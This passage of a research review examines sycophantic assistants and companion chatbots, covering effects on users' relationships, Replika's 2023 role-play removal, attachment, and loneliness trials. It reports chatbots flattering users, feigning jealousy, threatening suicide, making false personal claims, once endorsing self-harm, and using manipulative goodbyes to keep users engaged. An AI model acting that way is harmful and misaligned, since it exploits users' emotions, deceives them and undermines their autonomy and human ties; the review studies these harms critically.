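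The sycophantic assistant's advice was also less considerate of others and more focused on the user. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used the logs of the three-week study to count how often people asked the assistant to judge for them, for instance by telling them what to do or what someone else had meant. Such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. An assistant that contradicts people therefore leads them to hand over their judgement about as often as one that flatters them, perhaps because people ask for more opinions when an assistant gives firm ones.

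### Why satisfaction fell

To find out why people became less satisfied, Ibrahim and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which looks for an intermediate step between a cause and its effect. The step they identified was that the sycophantic assistant came close to matching the people in users' lives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman rates her sister 6 out of 7 for understanding her and a neutral assistant 3, so her sister clearly stands out. If a flattering assistant gets 5.8 instead, her sister no longer seems special, even though she is as understanding as before. Spending an hour explaining a problem to her sister may now feel like a lot of work for something the assistant offers in seconds.

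The explanation is plausible but less certain than the difference in satisfaction. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants but could not randomly assign how well an assistant compared with someone's friends. A quarrel with his brother in the second week, for example, might make a man both fonder of his assistant and less satisfied with his social life. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to change the comparison directly, perhaps by having some participants recall, before each session, a time when a friend understood them well.

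Rousseau worried about people who compare themselves with others and want to come first. Here the user compares other people with a machine and thinks less of them than before. He can do this without thinking any better of himself, and these participants' opinions of themselves did not rise significantly. Rousseau's remedies for vanity would therefore do little for him, because his friends would still take as long to answer his messages.

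### Ranking people against the machine

Maleki (2025), in *Beyond Dependency*, interviewed ten young Character.AI users and concluded that this comparison is a separate danger from dependence. One said of the people in their life, "I want them to treat me like AI does", and admitted to avoiding them. Another had tried confiding in friends and family, but they brushed the problem off, while the chatbot did not.

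Maleki describes a loop in which users who are dissatisfied with people return to the chatbot, which makes people seem even more disappointing. The interviews make this loop believable, but they cannot show how often it happens or whether the users' friends were disappointing to begin with.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had had a romantic relationship with an AI. A 19-year-old user of Grok, xAI's chatbot, said he could judge people better because he could "compare them to a perfect system". Because his companion accepted him unconditionally, another participant had begun to want a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. A woman with a boyfriend said she had become less interested in talking to him and called him probably the biggest victim of her chatbot.

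Some comparisons of this kind do no harm. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had an ex-boyfriend who never listened. Her chatbot did, and she decided to look for a man who would. Another, whose girlfriend had disliked him talking to anyone else, was confused at first when his chatbot encouraged him to live his own life. These users learned to expect something a decent person can provide, whereas the man who wanted obedience had acquired a standard that only someone in the bondsman's position could meet. It is reasonable to look for an assistant's patience or careful listening in other people, but not its constant availability or lack of needs.

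The same split appears in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 30 people in AI romances. One said that their relationship with their human partner improved after the chatbot relieved some of their stress. Another now sent pictures of scenery and good meals to the chatbot first, and sought validation from it rather than from friends. A third had started talking to a chatbot at her therapist's suggestion. She said she could not accept a neutral one because "he must be on my side". Her friends noticed that she had become calculating and was upset whenever anyone disagreed with her, and her therapist later advised her to rely on the chatbot less.

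Pang and colleagues think a chatbot amplifies whatever state of mind the user brings to it. That would explain why the outcomes differ so much, but it is hard to test with interviews, because almost any outcome can count as an amplified version of something already in the user.

Chen and Hiniker also describe a woman who said that, after so much validation from her chatbot, she found it difficult to comfort other people. If this is common, it would also harm users' friends, who would have good reason to be less satisfied with them. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same possibility but did not measure it.

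Other users rank the machine below people. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) examines how Chinese women used an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. One of them said that if she couldn't find a man like him, "maybe I'd rather not date at all". But the boyfriend talked to many women at once, and some posted their chats. The study's first author, who was keeping a diary of her own use, felt angry and betrayed when she saw other women calling themselves his wife. She concluded that his promises were hollow, and his sweet words lost their value for her because everyone got them. A user who consults an assistant in private seldom sees it flatter other people.

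Most of these people were in love with a chatbot or had volunteered to talk about their attachment to one, so we can't infer much from them about someone who asks ChatGPT for advice on a difficult boss. The Replika and ChatGPT users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) described their chatbots mostly as a supplement to human relationships, useful when friends were asleep or tired of the subject.

Teenagers seem to lean the same way. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about one in three find conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. That is a high proportion but still a minority, and Common Sense Media's head of research told Michigan Public, in *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), that teenagers still spend more time with their friends.

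### Which assistant people choose

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, labeled only as Models A, B and C, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split. Neither the order of the conversations nor the topic made a difference.

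People who chose the flattering assistant were more likely than the others to say that their assistant had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice objective. Many users apparently know the difference between good advice and pleasant company, and a small majority prefer pleasant company when they have to choose.

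Users do not seem to want as much flattery as possible. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective one and two sycophantic ones on everyday tasks. Users rated the objective assistant lower than all the others for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But the two sycophantic assistants did no better than the ordinary one on any of these measures, and users did not talk to them for longer. A company would therefore lose approval by making its assistant strictly objective, but might gain none by making it more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found little evidence that users' choices push companies towards more distorting forms of sycophancy.

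In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Replies generally seemed warmer as they became more affirming, then less warm once they became sycophantic. But when the subject was a conflict in a personal relationship, the most flattering replies seemed warmer again. Someone who has just quarrelled with her husband may take extravagant agreement as a sign that somebody is on her side. If so, companies have the most to gain from flattering users in conversations about relationship conflicts, where flattery can also do the most damage to a marriage.

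A choice made after three turns is also weak evidence of what people want in the longer run. Cheng, Lam and colleagues showed 198 people pairs of replies to personal questions. One reply in each pair gave a verdict, and the other helped the user think. When asked which they preferred, people chose the reply that helped the user think 46% of the time. When asked which would let them develop their own interpretation, they chose it 53% of the time, which is not reliably more than half. Thinking about their longer-term interests therefore changed people's choices only a little, though they may also have doubted that this kind of reply would help them think.

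Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that companies cannot leave the problem to users by letting them choose a personality, since most people would pick the flattering one. Warnings don't look much more promising. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels, including one about sycophancy and one about its impact, with no label. The labels changed what people thought of the assistant but not how much it swayed them. That leaves changes to the model itself, which the fifth study suggests would disappoint many users at first.

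### Whether other sources of regard survive

Someone who relies on an assistant for reassurance is freer if he can also get it elsewhere. By that standard, three weeks of flattery did limited damage. Participants saw other people as much as before and still mostly enjoyed it, but those people now compared less favorably with the assistant. This makes a user somewhat less free, because giving up the assistant is harder when the alternatives seem worse, and the company that runs it can take advantage of that by raising the price.

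The effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, although Rawls's and Habermas's views of esteem might lead us to expect close friends to protect people. Nor were they concentrated among people who already trusted AI advice. Friends may still offer some protection that the study did not detect, because detecting a difference between subgroups takes far more participants than detecting an overall effect.

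The researchers also paid participants to discuss their problems with an assistant on a schedule. Someone who completes 12 sessions for money may forget the assistant once the study ends, while a user who seeks one out may talk to it 12 times in a weekend. The results could therefore be too high for casual users and too low for devoted ones. They also rely on what participants reported about their own social lives, and someone who says he would ask the assistant as readily as his brother may still be asking his brother.

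Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. This is true if the effects last. A loss of a fifth of a point would be serious if it grew every month but would hardly matter if it disappeared as the novelty wore off, and three weeks is too short to tell which is more likely.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. When participants gave up AI for two weeks, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an assistant, so those people were evidently still available. But 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. Asking a colleague to check a spreadsheet is easier than asking a friend for reassurance after months of getting it from a machine, especially if the friend is no longer used to being asked.

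## Replika and Character.AI users: attachment, being needed, and loss

Unlike the people Ibrahim and colleagues paid to talk to an assistant they had not chosen, users of companion apps choose their own and sometimes pay to keep it. Still, most people who try one do not grow attached to it. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience with chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group had a higher rate. The people who post on companion forums or give interviews about their AI partners come mostly from this minority.

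### What users say they get

Replika dates from 2017, before sophisticated language models were available, but early users praised it for much the same things as users do now. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites early studies, including Skjuve and colleagues (2021), in which users reported feeling less lonely. The review *Human 2.0?* covers interviews with 21 Replika users, who described a friend that was always available and usually agreeable but could become addictive. According to Scientific American, in several posts from another early study, users called the app better than real friends because it listened and did not judge. But its accepting manner could be dangerous. When one user asked whether to cut themselves with a razor, the app replied that they should.

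Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. One writer found it less awkward to try out pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and realised that their assigned gender did not fit them. Another had the confidence to speak to a crush after practising romantic conversations with a chatbot. Attention and acceptance were enough for these users, who did not need the chatbot to have good judgment. But chatbots did not reliably affirm identities, and some ignored the gender or sexual orientation that users had specified for a character.

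Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young people who had dated an AI, probably the same 16 as in their other paper on AI romance. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts. One autistic man felt understood because his companion claimed to be autistic too, with a family that had disliked it. He thought the app was well worth $40. He may well have felt better, but his comfort depended on a false claim, since a chatbot has no family.

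Another participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, though a friend could have accepted her without calling the habit smart. She then began to trust the companion's judgement more and to ask for it more often.

HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 users, who often said they turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. Their emotional reliance then deepened in stages, much as it does between people.

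### The end of erotic role-play

Until early 2023, paying Replika users could flirt and "sext" with their companions. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's owner, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for everyone, including paying adults outside Italy. Companions that had flirted back now replied with lines such as "let's change the subject".

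Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote of sexual rejection and heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to their original companions. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, adds that Italy fined the company 5 million euros in 2025 and still bans the app.

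De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities in January and February 2023. Users wrote about 23 negative posts a day before the removal and 141 a day after. They were also posting four times as often overall, so the share of negative posts is a fairer measure. The paper's counts imply that this share rose from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused it. It is less clear how much of the reaction was grief. Sad posts were not significantly more common than angry ones, and people also get angry when a company takes away something they have paid for.

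Boles describes a larger, later study by De Freitas of 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About a fifth of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "can't cope", though such words are not a diagnosis. The share of Replika posts that were negative rose from 13% to 38%, while the share for ChatGPT rose less after a change of model in 2025. The 13% is about half the starting figure in the earlier paper on the same Replika event, so the size of the rise probably depends on how software sorts the posts.

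Surveys in the earlier paper are better evidence that users had lost more than a product. The researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they used had ceased to exist. The users expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app or car as to lose Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. Replika scored 64 out of 100 for mourning, and only a pet scored higher, at 75.

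In a separate survey, 101 users rated their Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. These users, recruited from Replika forums, felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. Some of them may have rated Replika above a close friend simply because their friendships were distant.

### Why a changed companion feels like a lost one

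Replika's users still had a chatbot to talk to in February 2023, but they felt a sense of loss, which De Freitas and colleagues explain by how people judge identity. Earlier research found that people see a change in someone's morality or personality as more disruptive to identity than a change in their memories. A companion that remembers its user but turns cold may therefore seem like somebody else. Small details can matter too. One writer in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues wanted back a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation.

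Many users also distinguish the companion from the company that runs it. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum post about research at the MIT Media Lab, this lets them believe that their companion still exists but the company has trapped or censored it. If they think the loss is reversible, they may get stuck trying to restore the old personality from archived chats.

Rousseau's child fights a refusal because the person who refused might relent. Luka did relent within two months, for users who had joined early enough. The reversal must have relieved them, but it also confirmed that the company could decide whether their companions were affectionate.

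Attachment also gives a company power over what its users spend. One of the teenagers posted that they kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Some users try to protect themselves by copying old conversations into a new account, and one built a replacement for the platform during an outage. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found people writing standing instructions to preserve a companion's behaviour, or moving it to another company's model. These methods give users some independence. But one writer expected that a copy on another service would not feel like the same companion, so a right to export chats would solve only part of the problem.

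None of this makes attachment a mistake in itself. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people security and make them more resilient, but that the risk is their exposure to what the company does. Luka had a good reason to keep minors away from sexual content, but it could have warned adults before changing their companions. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users get no closure when these relationships end, and proposes endings that leave users with social skills they can use with other people.

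### Companions that need their users

Some companions also claim to depend on the user. In "Too human and not human enough", an early analysis of forum posts about Replika, Laestadius and colleagues listed the chatbot's expressions of intense needs and demands among the features that may encourage emotional dependence, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* similarly warns that some bots' programming makes them appear to need daily visits, and that users can feel obliged to keep tending them.

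In recent examples from Chen and Hiniker, one woman told her companion each morning that she loved it, and it repeatedly asked whether she really did. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another woman began calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" in front of her companion because it had reacted jealously. She was hiding part of her life to keep a chatbot pleasant, a clear sign that relying on it had made her less free.

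A fourth participant had a companion on Character.AI that told her not to wear a dress to a party and threatened to kill itself when she wanted to break up. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. One companion "blocked" its user whenever they argued, and she used up her free messages trying to win it back and then had to pay for more.

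Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour a "relationship-based deceptive pattern", an interface design that benefits the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after relationships. Their interviews show the behaviour well but are weaker evidence of what the companies intended. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill man in a book. A language model may play a jealous lover because it has learned from many stories about them. Not every companion clung to its user. One participant's Replika told her it might be good to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it.

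Users can feel guilty towards a chatbot even when they know it is an AI. One teenager felt bad about pursuing someone at school because this seemed to hurt the chatbot, which the teenager knew was not real. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 Replika and Character.AI chat histories donated by 110 adults. One woman told her companion that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. At other times she worried that it no longer cared about her, because it had stopped sending gifts and poems. Reminding either user that the companion is an AI would probably not have helped much.

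### Manipulative goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye, and classified the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. Replies were manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five is 37%.

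The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation. It produced no manipulative replies, which suggests that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Of the other five apps' manipulative replies, about a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, about a fifth implied that the companion would suffer, and 13% used the language of physical restraint.

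The researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. When Jessie replied with an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When Jessie instead said it had "one more thing" to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times. This figure apparently refers to the message counts, and it looks so large partly because people sent so few messages after an ordinary goodbye.

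The plea "I exist solely for you" had the weakest effect, with people staying for 42 seconds. The researchers attributed the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that guilt or enjoyment contributed. Three-quarters of the people who wrote back after a manipulative message repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including 54% of those who answered the plea. In a later experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

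Even if pleading with new users is bad for business, pleas may well work better on the people who are most attached, whom this experiment did not test. Its participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and people seldom feel guilty about leaving a stranger. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete her Replika after her exams, and its emotional farewell made her doubt the decision.

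Account-deletion pages are better evidence of what companies intend than a companion's jealous replies, because a company controls the wording of those pages directly and can't excuse it as the chatbot's improvisation. Neuroscience News quotes a Character.AI message warning people who delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared".

### Whether being needed is a kind of esteem

Being needed can feel like good evidence of one's worth. A retired nurse may miss her patients' reliance on her more than their thanks. Honneth tied esteem to what a person's abilities contribute to others, and someone who needs help gives the helper a chance to contribute. A companion chatbot that claims to be lost without its user seems to offer this chance to people who have few other ways to contribute.

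Even between people, however, needing someone is different from esteeming them. A baby needs its mother without an opinion of her abilities, and a drowning man needs whoever is standing on the bank. Need suggests esteem only when someone who could have gone elsewhere chooses a person for qualities she actually has. Jessie's plea went to everyone in one group of the experiment, regardless of what they had said in the previous 15 minutes.

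A mother who feeds her baby still achieves something, because the baby was hungry. There is no good evidence that a companion chatbot is anxious while its user is away, so a woman who spends her morning reassuring one has relieved nobody's anxiety. Nor has she made anything, whereas Hegel's bondsman produced a table through his service. The company needs her time and subscription, but it can find her useful without esteeming her.

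A defender might answer that people enjoy looking after pretend creatures, as children do with dolls, and that a user's patience and kindness are real even if the companion's need is not. This is fair when the user treats the relationship as a game, but that is harder when the companion insists that its love and suffering are real. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought that her companion might feel alive only while she was talking to it. Someone who believes this would find it hard to stop talking to the companion, even for a week. Designers who want lonely users to feel needed would do better to encourage them to help other people.

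### Attachment or addiction

Researchers disagree about whether to call heavy reliance on companion chatbots attachment or addiction. Many use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six signs of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with other parts of life, and draws them back after they quit. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue for applying this kind of framework to chatbot use.

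Shen (2026) and colleagues at the University of British Columbia looked for such signs in posts by chatbot users. Some users could not stop thinking about a chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) mentions one user who had chest pain when not chatting, but notes that AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics see too little evidence that AI addiction impairs people's lives, but reply that real problems may go undiagnosed.

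In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched 248,830 Reddit posts and used a language model to identify the role a companion played in each of 8,207 interactions. Friends made up 36% and romantic partners 31%. Strong attachment appeared in 15% of the interactions with romantic partners. Disruption of daily life was most associated with companions that acted as coaches, at 25%, compared with 19% for guardians and 17% for friends. Coaches may rank above romantic partners, who might seem the greater danger, because people who consult a coach already have trouble at work or at home. The posts don't establish whether the trouble or the coaching came first.

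The study also counts much that few people would call addiction. In its example, a user who sends an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ends up blushing and distracted at work shows two of the six signs. Agarwal and colleagues also relabel Griffiths's sign of escalating use as "attachment to chatbot", which makes it easy to mistake affection for addiction. Another study, covered in the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, similarly defines AI addiction as excessive attachment together with difficulty stopping.

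Nguyen and colleagues found behaviour related to overreliance in 63% of the chat histories and harm in 10.5%. The 63% is less alarming than it sounds because the most common behaviours were confiding in the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. Only five histories contained a claim that the AI alone could meet the user's needs, and only one contained a compulsive return.

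Their list of harms also includes "dependency" and "attachment", so the overlap they report between overreliance and harm is partly due to how they define harm. Their rate of harm could still be an underestimate, since transcripts leave out anything the user never mentions, such as a lost friendship.

Namvarpour and colleagues judge dependence mainly by what it displaces. One poster was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it because thoughts of the chatbot kept intruding. This is a more useful test than hours of use or warmth of feeling because it focuses on the harm reliance does. The posts cannot show how common such cases are.

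The word "dependence" therefore covers quite different things:

| Source | Evidence | What counts as dependence |
|---|---|---|
| *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* | A survey of 123 Replika users | Signs such as withdrawal symptoms |
| Shen and colleagues | Posts by chatbot users | Signs of addiction, such as conflict and relapse |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 8,207 interactions described on Reddit | Any of six signs, as inferred by a language model |
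| Nguyen and colleagues | 114 donated chat histories | Reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or reduces autonomy, judged by 14 behaviours |
| Namvarpour and colleagues | 3,930 posts, probably by teenagers | Use that displaces sleep, schoolwork or other people |

In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 51 papers and likewise concluded that labels such as attachment, problematic use and dependence refer to different processes. Of the 22 papers with new data, Yan rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and graded the papers alone, so another reviewer might have graded some differently. Even so, recognizing a new psychiatric disorder would require much stronger evidence than this.

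*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, suggests a distinction, as a hypothesis to test, between a meaningful bond and an inability to adapt when a particular AI changes or disappears. This idea fits the Replika case better than addiction does, because many users wanted the same companion back, whereas an addict would presumably have accepted a similar substitute. Addiction better describes someone who keeps trying to quit and cannot.

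Whether a user is described as addicted or attached affects what a company should do. Losing access might start an addicted user's recovery, but for an attached user it could be closer to a bereavement. One writer in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues had used an app to manage their mental health until the platform barred minors. Other young users accepted that platforms should protect them from sexual material, but wanted time to adjust and somewhere else to turn.

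## Trials and long-term studies of loneliness and dependence

People who grieve for a companion chatbot must have valued it, but it may still have left them as lonely as before. Psychologists define loneliness as the distress of having less social connection than one wants, so a person can be lonely in a marriage or content living alone. Researchers have tested how chatbots affect loneliness over periods from 15 minutes to a year. The short experiments find that chatbots relieve loneliness, but the longer studies mostly find no benefit, or find that people who use chatbots for company are worse off.

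### From 15 minutes to a week

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people to rate their loneliness before and after a 15-minute activity. They randomly assigned participants to talk to a companion chatbot, talk to another person, use YouTube or sit alone with their thoughts. A fifth group talked to a chatbot they had been told was a person. Talking to the companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than using YouTube. It also helped more than people had predicted.

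The comparison with another person is not very precise. The researchers recruited 601 people but analysed only 296, because the rest failed a comprehension check. The exclusions probably did not distort the result, since most of those people got the same confusing question wrong and the findings held when the researchers included them. But they probably left only about 50 people in each of the smaller groups, too few to detect a modest difference between a chatbot and a person. The other person was also a stranger taking part in the same paid study, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a chatbot compares with a friend.

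How much relief people get seems to depend on how the chatbot talks to them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect, and a helpful but unempathetic one reduced loneliness a little. One that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced it most. De Freitas and colleagues think this is mainly because users felt heard, meaning they believed someone had understood them and listened with respect. A chatbot can give that impression without telling users they are right or talented, so removing flattery might preserve most of the relief. However, the experiment did not vary flattery separately, and the upbeat chatbot may well have flattered users.

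In another experiment, people talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and it kept reducing their loneliness. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), calls these reductions momentary, so the participants could have been as lonely as ever between conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues also read app reviews. About 20% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika's reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, and its other reviews averaged 4.0. In an article for To Vima, De Freitas concludes that the more people used companion apps to reduce loneliness, the more they got out of them. The working paper's more cautious conclusion is justified, because the comparison between companion apps covered only five. If an app didn't help lonely people, they may also have deleted it without writing a review.

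### Two to four weeks

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did.

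The researchers designed Sam around principles from relationship science, and according to UBC Psychology it showed more empathy than the human partners did. But students gave less back to it. Few people would feel that they had helped Sam in the way that one nervous first-year helps another by cheering them up.

The trial also helps explain why a person did no better than a chatbot in the 15-minute experiment. Contact with that stranger ended when the time was up, whereas the students in Vancouver heard from the same person every day and might hope to meet them, so each conversation could lead to friendship. First-year students may be unusually easy to help this way, however, because they live among thousands of people who are also looking for friends. A housebound widower might gain less from texting a stranger.

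Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either text a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had more effect on their relationships with family and friends. But people who readily see a chatbot as humanlike may also be more inclined to report that it affected their relationships.

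*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment by Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to a chatbot that communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice. They also assigned them to talk about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. At the end, they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

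None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had. In an earlier abstract of the same paper, from March 2025, voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage faded with heavy use, and personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. The researchers no longer put forward those results, so citations of the experiment as evidence for voice chatbots, or against personal conversations, are out of date.

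The result about heavy use is also weaker than it looks, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot and may have used it more when they were already lonely. Since every participant had a chatbot, the experiment cannot show whether having one for a month is better or worse than having none.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a French experiment in which half of the participants were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The participants asked to talk to AI found the conversations pleasant on average, but they ended up lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others. They also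 ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the analysis plan written before the trial, set out rival explanations, and the results fit the more pessimistic ones. Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words, or might make them dwell on those worries. Feeling better might encourage people to see their friends, or the chatbot might replace those friends. The plan also suggests that by taking the user's side in a quarrel, a chatbot might make reconciliation less likely.

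They do not show which of these explanations is right. The comparison group did not spend time each day on their personal concerns without AI, so the daily attention to those concerns might have done the harm, with or without a machine. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have helped to separate the effect of that attention from the effect of the AI. The extra dinners eaten alone suggest that AI replaced some company, although people who feel low also stay at home more. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that AI replaces company, since people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became a little less lonely.

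The French result is also an average over people whom the researchers asked to confide in AI, many of whom would not otherwise have done so. It is therefore good evidence against recommending chatbots to the public as a cure for loneliness, but weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion themselves.

### How small an effect the trials could detect

The trials differ so much in size that finding no effect means different things in each. The table gives the difference that each trial had about an 80% chance of detecting. The French figure comes from the trial's own plan. The others are rough estimates that assume equal groups, and they would be somewhat smaller if they accounted for people's loneliness at the start.

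| Trial | Length | Chatbot compared with | Detectable difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Another person | About 0.6 |
| UBC | Two weeks | A one-sentence journal | About 0.4 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Three weeks | Word games | About 0.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | About 0.2 |
| Fréget and colleagues | Four weeks | Carrying on as usual | 0.06 |

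The trials' different results may be consistent with each other. If a few weeks of personal conversations with AI made the average person lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation, the French trial would almost certainly detect it, while the trials by UBC and by Guingrich and Graziano would most likely report no effect. Together, the results are strong evidence against a large benefit for the average user over a few weeks, and the best guess is a small harm.

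That harm may be too small for most people to notice. If loneliness scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a tenth of a standard deviation is a quarter of a point. But the trial measured the effect of asking people to talk to AI, and some presumably skipped days, so the effect on those who talked to it daily could be larger.

### Four months to a year

Year-long studies have to follow people who choose for themselves whether to use a companion chatbot, because nobody has randomly assigned people to use one for that long. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to PsyPost, 2,149 people took part and 979 completed every survey.

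Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who became more isolated used chatbots more for social purposes later, and people who used them more were more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

The broader measure is more stable, so four months may be too short for chatbot use to change it. Chatbots might also affect how isolated a person feels on a given day without much changing their friendships. Or the result on the single question may be due to chance, a real possibility in a study that the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes as exploratory. The results support little more than Dunn's conclusion in that article that turning to AI for companionship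 can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbots using terms like "friend" or "romantic partner". The measure of well-being combined six ratings on a seven-point scale, covering loneliness, mood, life satisfaction, social support and belonging. People who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a point lower than others who used chatbots equally intensively. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots more and those who were more willing to tell them personal things.

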